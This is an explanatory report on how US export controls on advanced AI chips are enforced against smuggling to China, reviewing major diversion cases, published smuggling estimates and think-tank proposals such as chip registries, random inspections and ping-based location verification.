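# Think-tank proposals for stronger enforcement of US AI chip export controls

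## How the export controls are enforced and how many chips are smuggled

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to China. Sellers need a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

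Large numbers of these chips reach China anyway. This is called diversion, which means that a controlled item goes to a buyer or country that BIS did not authorize to receive it. The usual method for AI chips is re-export, in which a company in, say, Malaysia buys the chips as if for its own use and then ships them to China.

Several think tanks have proposed ways to stop the smuggling. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald made the most detailed proposals, in two working papers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) condenses and extends *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a longer study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Grunewald and Fist updated it in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, funded. Fist directs emerging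 technology policy at the Institute for Progress and is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, and Grunewald is a researcher at IAPS. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the recommendations are Fist and Grunewald's own.

### What the controls cover

BIS first imposed the controls in October 2022, on all chips above certain performance thresholds. Nvidia, which has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips that stayed under the limits. Grunewald and Fist estimate that these performed only 10 to 30 percent worse than the originals. In October 2023 BIS tightened the rules to cover them too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.

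BIS began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of the chips, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The US lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

In January 2026 BIS went further and relaxed its policy on the much stronger H200 and comparable chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. It had in effect presumed that it would refuse a license, but now it decides case by case. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce supply to US customers, that the Chinese buyer has screening procedures, and that the chips have been independently tested in the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licensing records, released by a House committee in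 November, that list approvals for more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia has said that it stopped shipping H200s to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

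As of early December 2026, a Chinese company can apply for a license to buy H200-class chips with some chance of approval. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200) also requires a license, and BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that this applies to any buyer whose ultimate parent company is Chinese, wherever the buyer is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) covers the dispute over whether that had always been the rule. Another BIS rule, in force since November 19, extends licensing to five more countries and to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

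Chinese firms have an incentive to smuggle chips because they can't legally buy ones as powerful as those sold elsewhere. Grunewald and Fist estimate that in mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for AI training as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Permission to export H200s to China will narrow the gap between legal and banned chips only if the H200s are shipped.

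### How BIS enforces them

BIS relies mostly on sellers to screen their buyers, watch for red flags and report violations, and does not track chips around the world itself. Its officials also carry out end-use checks, confirming before or after shipment that a buyer is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. They did about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, across all controlled products. With an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024, BIS cannot do many more. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China, and according to CNAS's 2023 paper, it has "no reliable way of knowing where chips are supposed to be located".

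BIS has considerable legal powers. It can fine a company without proving that the company knew of the violation. In 2023 it imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling hard drives to the Chinese firm Huawei. It can also suspend a company's export privileges, stop some shipments in transit, extend the license requirement to countries that smugglers pass through, and put a foreign firm on the Entity List, which restricts what US companies may sell to it. These tools work far better against a company with offices in the United States than against a shell company in Southeast Asia.

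Criminal liability is narrower, because under the 2018 act an exporter commits a crime only if it willfully violates the rules or willfully helps someone else violate them. A seller who never learned where the chips went has therefore not committed a crime. BIS could still impose a civil fine, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so without evidence that the seller knew of the violation. In December 2024, staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a failure to investigate strong warning signs as a "knowing" violation.

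Grunewald and Fist conclude that this gives companies a reason to know as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, as long as they do the minimum needed to avoid legal trouble. The structure of the supply chain makes it easy for them not to know. Nvidia mostly sells chips to partners such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers, typically with eight chips each. The partners sell the servers to AI labs and cloud companies, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. Nvidia often helps negotiate the largest orders, but on smaller ones it may be three or four sales away from the final owner.

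Nvidia, however, has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and widespread smuggling could lead BIS to close off whole export markets, as it partly did in November 2026. But the whole industry would share that loss, and it would come well after the seller had collected the revenue from a doubtful sale.

### Three cases

Reporters at The Information reconstructed one order from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's most advanced chip, from a broker in Malaysia for $120 million, or roughly $50,000 each. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company, with a local business website and email address, so that the buyer would look Malaysian. The order was big enough to trigger a mandatory site visit by Nvidia staff, so the broker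 had rented space in a Malaysian data center. The chips stayed there for some weeks after they arrived, then left for China.

Anyone who checked would have found a Malaysian customer and a data center with the right chips. The inspection confirmed only that the chips were there that day.

The largest criminal case to date is similar but involves goods worth about twenty times as much. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Supermicro: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the arrest of Liaw and Sun and listed Chang as a fugitive. Prosecutors allege a conspiracy, beginning around 2024, to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through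 a Southeast Asian company that concealed the real customers. They also allege that forged documents and dummy servers were used to mislead inspectors. According to Patel's (2026) *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummy servers.

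The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers that went to the Southeast Asian company. Epoch AI's researchers found that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, from shipments in April and May 2025. But prosecutors also allege that most of what the company ordered at the defendants' direction went on to China.

Prosecutors have proved less than that so far. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, and other news reports). Liaw denies the charges, and Patel gives March 2027 as the new date for his trial, so no jury has yet considered the total.

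A third case has produced no public charges. Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg, while Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed's sites located the equivalent of about 86,000. Commerce Department investigators began looking at the company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Megaspeed denies any diversion and says that reviews by BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of violations (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026).

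Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed because of this case. For years the company responded to reports of smuggling by saying that it insists on strict compliance from its customers and partners, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. On October 29, 2026, Huang said of Megaspeed's chips that Nvidia had "counted every one" (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026)). On December 1, two House committees interviewed him under oath behind closed doors. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) treats this as a reversal, but it is a limited one. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip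 Diversion to China* (2026) also reports a written statement in which Huang maintained that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted no chips.

### Estimating the total

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, and there is little documentary evidence of the smuggling. In *Covert Compute*, written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. Kondi found 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments together worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. Kondi believes that these findings almost certainly understate the problem. Still, they are a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars that published estimates imply, and the difference comes from modeling.

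| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, best guess | 2023 | hundreds of chips | up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, if smugglers made a concerted effort | 2024 | 12,500 chips | hundreds to hundreds of thousands |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

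The last row uses a different unit, the H100-equivalent. This is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so one newer chip can count as more than two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total through 2025 is about 466,000 physical chips. Its estimate for 2024 alone is close to Grunewald and Fist's.

In 2023, Fist and Grunewald estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China the following year. By 2025 they had concluded that such an effort was under way, and their estimate for 2024 was eleven times that number. They pointed to China's long record of acquiring restricted US technology, the superiority of American chips, reports of very large deals in several newspapers, and 132 listings for banned chips that they found on three Chinese websites. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400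 for single cards. Applying those averages to all 57 server listings and 75 single-card listings gives 98,400 chips, close to their estimate of around 100,000 on offer. They call this data patchy and likely unreliable, and some of the listings may be fake.

The 140,000 figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. The main pathway in the simulation is resale inside China, which it calculates by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. The range for vendors is 38 to 150, centered on the roughly 70 that The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024. The range for sales is 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month.

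For ranges this wide, a reasonable midpoint is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the low end times the high end. That gives √(38 × 150) ≈ 75 vendors and √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130 chips a month per vendor, or roughly 118,000 chips a year, close to the published median. The table shows the results at the ends of each range.

| Chips smuggled per year | 17 a month each | 130 a month each | 1,000 a month each |
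|---|---|---|---|
| 38 vendors | 7,800 | 59,000 | 456,000 |
| 75 vendors | 15,400 | 118,000 | 906,000 |
| 150 vendors | 30,600 | 235,000 | 1,800,000 |

The estimate varies by a factor of four across the range of vendor numbers and by a factor of 59 across the range of sales per vendor. It therefore depends mostly on sales per vendor, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. The paper's average of the news reports is about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of its range. If 75 vendors sold at that average, the total would be around 15,000 chips a year.

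The paper's estimate is higher because a few reported deals were very large (2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips), and a handful of vendors on that scale can sell more chips than all the others combined. The most professional smugglers are also presumably the ones that reporters never meet. But the paper acknowledges that journalists are more likely to hear about big orders, which would make the typical vendor smaller than the reports suggest. The midpoint of 130 chips a month is a judgment about how these biases balance out, since nobody has measured the typical vendor's sales.

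In the model's other pathway, smugglers set up real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, buy in bulk from server makers, and divert part of each purchase. The model assumes one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. It assigns only a 20 percent chance that this was happening in 2024 alongside the resale trade. The two biggest alleged cases since then look more like this pathway than the small-vendor trade, because in each a single company in Southeast Asia bought billions of dollars' worth of servers.

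Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate uses those cases directly. Epoch AI listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25 percent (a note to the same report gives the upper end as 60 percent).

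The estimate depends heavily on the share of diversion assumed to come to light, as a rough calculation shows. If three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro volume, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, then reducing the total by a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If that is a quarter of all diversion, the true total is about 600,000. At 80 percent it is about 190,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's own median estimate using this method is 530,000. The 25 percent rate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI says the evidence does not let it choose between high and low rates with confidence.

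Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also dominate the list, accounting for about 250,000 of its roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case has yet to go to trial, and the Megaspeed case may turn out to involve no smuggling. Epoch AI allows for the second possibility by letting the Megaspeed figure range from zero to 50,000 chips, but an acquittal in the Supermicro case or a full accounting of Megaspeed's hardware would still change the estimate considerably.

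Epoch AI's other estimate adapts the CNAS model of the resale market. It uses the same range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024, a wider range for 2025, and essentially the same range of sales per vendor, which gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI averaged its two estimates to get 660,000. Averaging makes the result look more certain than either estimate alone, because the combined lower bound is 290,000, compared with 180,000 for the diversion estimate and 230,000 for the resale estimate.

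The agreement between the CNAS and Epoch AI figures should count for less than it seems to, because Epoch AI's researchers write that the CNAS model strongly inspired their own. They also thank both Grunewald and Fist for feedback. A 2025 estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, which Epoch AI cites as a comparison, also starts from the CNAS number. If the sales-per-vendor range is wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The diversion-based estimate is a more independent check and points to hundreds of thousands of chips, but it depends on a detection rate that nobody knows. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has since put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Converting that measure of electrical power into a number of chips would require assumptions about which models they were.

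## Proposals for licensing, chip registration and inspection

Estimates of smuggling vary so widely partly because BIS has no record of where exported chips should be. In the 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS create one and test it by inspecting chips at random. They looked for measures that BIS could run with few staff and without new money from Congress. They also preferred measures that apply at the point of sale, since a handful of companies sell nearly all AI chips.

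### A registry and random inspections

The plan would first require exporters of AI chips to obtain a license. BIS would grant it under a presumption of approval, meaning it would normally approve exporters that meet certain conditions. One condition would be to report each chip's ID and owner to a central registry. Owners would then have to tell BIS when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip.

Every two weeks, BIS would pick a random set of chip IDs and notify the owners. Each owner would have to mail the chip to one of about 30 offices of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm abroad. The deadline for mailing it would have to be short enough that nobody could secretly bring a chip back from China in time. Staff would read the chip's ID, look for signs of tampering, check the package receipts to confirm that it came from the expected place, and send it back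 within a day or two.

If a chip didn't arrive or failed inspection, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the current owner's premises, or issue a temporary denial order, which would stop the owner from buying more.

Fist and Grunewald calculate the number of inspections with this formula:

inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

S is the number of controlled chips outside the United States, N is the smallest number of smuggled chips that the program should detect, p is the required probability of finding at least one of them, and ln is the natural logarithm. If N of the S chips are missing, a randomly chosen chip is in place with probability 1 − N/S, and n randomly chosen chips are all in place with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 1 − p, the accepted risk of finding nothing, and solving for n gives the formula.

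In 2023, Fist and Grunewald put the number of chips abroad (S) at about 1 million. They set the number of smuggled chips (N) at 10,000, roughly the number in a large AI training cluster, and the probability of finding at least one of them (p) at 0.9. That gives ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, or around 18 chips in each two-week draw. With 10 million chips abroad, BIS would need about 4,600 inspections a year, which the paper rounds up to 5,000.

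A pilot would cost less than $1 million, according to the paper, because BIS would only have to build the registry and could use some of its existing end-use checks for the inspections. But if officials did all 460 inspections in person, they would use nearly half of the roughly 1,000 checks BIS carries out in a year.

The full program would cost about $11 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 staff and $800,000 for replacement chips to lend to owners. Fist and Grunewald give a range of $10–12 million for a program able to inspect 30,000 chips a year, but that doesn't cover carrying out that many inspections. At their figure of $200 per inspection, 30,000 inspections would bring the total to nearly $17 million.

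The burden on data centers looks small. BIS would call in about one chip in 2,000 each year. Fist and Grunewald estimate that around 5 percent of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100, fail each year under heavy use. If so, data centers already replace about 100 times as many chips as BIS would call in.

### How much the inspections would reveal

The 90 percent figure depends on complete records. If half of the 10,000 smuggled chips never entered the registry, because they left the United States before it existed or because someone took them out undeclared, the same 229 inspections would have only a 68 percent chance of finding a missing chip. The chance also falls if smugglers remove the chips gradually over the six months, since fewer are missing during the early inspections.

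If BIS draws every chip with equal probability, its chance of detecting a missing chip is the same whether the missing chips all belonged to one company or to a hundred. Fist and Grunewald suggest giving up some of this protection to save effort, by inspecting trusted cloud companies less often and exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. If BIS could safely ignore half of all chips, it would need only 114 inspections per half-year. But smugglers could switch to the kinds of purchases BIS ignored, and could get 10,000 chips through 1,250 purchases of eight. Fist and Grunewald would therefore keep the exemption for small purchases only while they remain a small part of the market.

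A single missing chip proves little, because the sample has a 20 percent chance of including one even if only 1,000 are missing. If owners had scrapped or resold 1 percent of their chips without telling BIS, the inspections would also give the same result as if 10,000 chips had been smuggled to China. Only a follow-up investigation can distinguish the two, and it takes far more staff time than the ten minutes the paper allows for examining a chip.

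If inspectors find every chip they look for, BIS can be fairly confident that fewer than 10,000 are missing. Fist and Grunewald wanted much stronger assurance, since their stated goal was to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Their formula gives the cost of checking for smaller numbers of missing chips.

| Inspections a year, at 90 percent confidence per half-year | To detect 10,000 missing chips | To detect 1,000 | To detect 100 |
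|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million chips abroad | 460 | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 10 million chips abroad | 4,600 | 46,000 | 460,000 |

Random inspection is therefore a poor way to find a few hundred chips, but it would be a good way to measure smuggling on the scale researchers now suspect. If 140,000 out of 10 million chips were missing, 2,300 inspections would reveal about 32 missing chips, compared with two or three if 10,000 were missing. Half a year of inspections with good records could show which end of Grunewald and Fist's range for 2024 was closer to the truth.

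The program would be less likely to catch a particular smuggler. It would have a 42 percent chance of selecting at least one chip in the first six months from an order of 2,400, like the one that went through Malaysia, and the shell company might no longer exist by then.

Mailing in the chip has one advantage over a site visit because staff read the ID from the chip itself, not from a sticker like those the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved. Even so, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concluded in 2026 that mail-in checks are not secure enough.

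### A duty to report large transfers

By 2025, Grunewald and Fist were proposing a lighter requirement that companies notify BIS when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location abroad within three months. BIS could introduce this under its existing powers, and an appendix to their paper contains draft text for the EAR.

The proposal needs no new license and no inspection offices. It also covers re-exports and changes of ownership, so BIS would learn about later sales, when Nvidia often loses track of its chips. Officials planning an end-use check would have a current address to visit and could compare the reports with Nvidia's and server makers' sales records.

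Chip registration is weak because it would rely on smugglers to report on themselves. A shell company could report that its chips were still in Malaysia when they had gone to China, or report nothing, and BIS would find out only by checking. A false report would still help prosecutors, because lying to BIS violates the EAR and is evidence of the willfulness that a criminal charge requires.

Small dealers could also stay under the threshold. If each chip counts as one item, a company could move 99 chips a quarter, or 396 a year, without reporting it. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average vendor sold about 200 a year. The rule would be much more likely to catch the bulk buyers in Southeast Asia, who account for most of the volume in the alleged cases.

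### Screening buyers

Fist and Grunewald's 2023 plan also included a license for high-volume exports, again with a presumption of approval. To get it, a seller would have to screen its customers in ways BIS specified. The paper's examples are visiting the final user's facilities before or after shipment, having staff in the United States approve the sale, and requiring the buyer by contract to get a BIS license before reselling any chips. If US staff had to approve each large sale, US authorities could more easily hold someone accountable for it.

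BIS could limit the paperwork by reviewing each buyer once and then allowing unlimited shipments to it. It could define "high-volume" by adapting an existing rule for low-value shipments, which forbids splitting an order to stay under the limit. The paper acknowledges that smugglers could split their purchases anyway.

BIS adopted a similar approach for data centers in October 2024. Under a new authorization, BIS certifies a foreign data center, and exporters can then ship to it without applying for individual licenses (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The host country's government must also assure the United States that the technology will be safe and secure. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the January 2026 BIS rule on H200-class chips, also attaches screening conditions to sales in China.

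A one-time review works best against fake companies and less well against a real cloud company that passes and later diverts some of the chips it buys. The site visits are also less reliable than they sound, as the Malaysian case showed.

In 2025, Grunewald and Fist recommended that Nvidia, other chip companies and their distributors spend more on investigating customers, demand the same of the firms they sell to, and report to BIS on the specific measures they take. They noted that AI chip companies lack defense companies' long experience with sensitive exports.

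The reports to BIS are the most important part of this recommendation, because a company that has told BIS in writing how it screens its customers will find it harder to claim ignorance. However, the recommendation is voluntary, and it asks companies to spend money on screening that would reduce their sales. BIS's January 2025 due-diligence rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, deals with the factories that make and package chips, which come before distributors in the supply chain.

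The 2023 paper suggested that the United States encourage nine governments to run their own end-use checks: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would help train their officers, and the United States could offer something in return as part of a trade agreement.

Local authorities have powers that BIS lacks abroad. Singapore, for example, arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. But these governments want data-center investment, which gives them a reason not to investigate closely. US policy toward the nine has also diverged since 2023. In July, BIS (2026) gave the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies there license-free access to advanced chips.

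### Tracking shipments

CNAS deliberately left out measures aimed at shipping routes into China. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study by Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives such measures much more weight. It divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, getting them past customs controls, shipping them out of the port, and transshipping them through an intermediate country.

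For the first stage, Harithas recommends that the government certify chip distributors. For the later stages, sellers would have to use preapproved logistics companies, assigned at the time of sale, and digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper ones. If a shipment didn't arrive within a set time, the logistics company would have to tell BIS, which could make a spot check. Harithas also wants better data-analysis software and regional units where BIS experts work with local customs officers.

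Unlike the CNAS registry, this would alert BIS while the chips are still in transit. It would help most when smugglers divert a shipment on the way to its declared destination. In the Malaysian case the chips did arrive, so the logistics company would have had nothing to report. Catching that kind of smuggling would require tracking every later shipment or adding a registry or notification rule.

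### The November 2026 rule

BIS has since imposed a broad license requirement on advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement is in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule filed on November 16. All of these countries except Brazil were on CNAS's 2023 list. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the rule after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

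Under the rule, sellers can no longer excuse an unlicensed shipment by saying they didn't know the buyer had a Chinese parent. Sales to such buyers have required a license since November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but a seller who mistook a Malaysian shell company for a genuine local business had no reason to apply. Now a shipment to Malaysia needs a license even if the buyer appears to be Malaysian.

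Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan's (2026) *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The other main part of the rule covers remote access, which no chip registry would detect. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center abroad while the chips stay at the address on file. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

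Suppliers now need a license if they know that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

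Parts of the rule resemble the think-tank proposals. Exporters and data centers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which makes it compulsory to do some of the screening that CNAS recommended. The reports on sales to American-owned buyers are a little like the 2025 notification proposal, but they cover the buyers probably least likely to smuggle.

BIS's summary of the rule includes no chip registry, random inspections or certified distributors. Fist and Grunewald suggested trade incentives for countries that run their own checks, but BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

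The overlap does not show that the papers led to the rule, because reported smuggling cases had already drawn attention to Malaysia and Singapore, and anyone listing risky countries would probably have included them. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented for a BIS rule.

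Businesses in the five countries face new costs. An unnamed industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects Thai data centers to pay more for chips, wait longer for them and hire staff to check customers. The source also expects the exemption to favor Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local competitors. These predictions come from one person and include no figures. BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027.

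BIS will have more work too. It must now process applications for five more countries, including two of the region's main data-center hubs, and it has said it will review the data-center applications case by case. CNAS had proposed a presumption of approval and one-time reviews to avoid such a burden. A license also does little to stop an approved buyer from reselling its chips unless someone checks later, and in 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

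## Proposals for verifying where chips are

BIS has too few officers in Asia to visit the chips it licenses, so several think tanks have proposed checking the chips' locations remotely. Location verification is any method a chip's owner uses to show that the chip is still in an authorized place. The leading candidate is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a server at a known place to calculate the farthest the chip could be from that server.

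### How the ping method works

A trusted operator sets up "landmark" servers in several countries. One of them sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server also times the exchange, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

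maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed / 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 km a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a message, the signals have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km. That rules out mainland China and the island province of Hainan, which is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

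An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. In a 10-millisecond round trip, even light in a vacuum could reach only 1,500 km away. As Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than the intended buyer. GPS is much more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

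A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is in China, because cables rarely run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. How fast a reply must be to rule out China depends on how close the server is to China, as these approximate straight-line distances show.

| Landmark server | Distance to the nearest part of China | Reply time needed to rule out China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | under 20 milliseconds |
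| Bangkok | 800 km | under 8 milliseconds |
| Hanoi | 140 km | under 1.4 milliseconds |

The method therefore suits Malaysia and Singapore well. In northern Vietnam, it would work only for chips with a fast, direct connection to a nearby server.

The operator learns where a chip is to within tens or hundreds of miles, and nothing about the data on it. This protects the owner's privacy, but it also means the operator can't tell from pings who is using the chip, and so wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting computing power in Malaysia.

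### The IAPS and CNAS proposals

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne argued for the method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). They concluded that chip companies could soon introduce a software-only version, which would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They suggested that companies start with the chips most at risk of diversion.

Grunewald and Fist built on this in their 2025 CNAS paper. They proposed that Nvidia add the feature by updating its chips' firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Landmark servers would then ping the chips, and foreign buyers could import them only on the condition that they periodically prove the chips' location.

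This would have helped in the Malaysian case. The chips would have responded from the data center there until someone unplugged them, and then all 2,400 would have stopped responding at about the same time. Random inspections would probably have missed them.

By the time BIS noticed, the chips might already be in China, where BIS can do little. The main benefit would be identifying the buyer before it could order more.

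Some chips might never come online outside China. BIS would notice that they weren't responding to pings only if it had a list of the chips that should respond, which is one reason Brass and Aarne recommend combining pings with a chip registry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), a later IAPS report, also notes that pings give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

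Chips also stop responding for reasons other than smuggling, such as hardware failure. At Fist and Grunewald's failure rate of 5 percent a year, 1 million chips abroad would produce 50,000 false alarms a year, far more than BIS could check. BIS would have to concentrate on suspicious patterns, such as every chip in a data center going offline in the same week, and would miss smaller losses.

The method's other weakness is that replies might be faked. It depends on only the chip having its secret key, but Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but nobody has yet shown that it works on the hundreds of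 thousands of chips a real system would cover.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared pings with the alternatives in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*. They looked at five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to

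They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview CSET published in October, Feldgoise told Tavenner that the rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Video is not secure, for example, because a smuggler could stage a tour of a data center or generate one with AI, as Avellar notes.

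The CSET researchers compared the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Pings also scale better, since each inspection needs an inspector, while pinging one more chip costs almost nothing. Running so many scenarios reduces the risk that a wrong guess about any one number skews the result, but the result could still be wrong if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption.

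CSET's researchers would still use physical inspections to follow up on leads. Avellar similarly recommends pings as the first check, followed by a video or site inspection when something looks wrong.

The CSET team concluded that BIS could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Brass and Aarne's $1 million estimate covers something different, a software-only scheme, so the two assessments do not necessarily conflict. Over three years, $1 million comes to about $333,000 a year, enough for roughly one person at the $300,000 per employee that CNAS budgeted for its inspection program.

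CSET proposes a central system with inspectors to investigate its leads. Ten inspectors at CNAS's rate would cost $3 million a year, nine times the annual cost of the whole IAPS scheme. The software may well be as cheap as Brass and Aarne thought, but BIS would also have to pay people to act on the leads.

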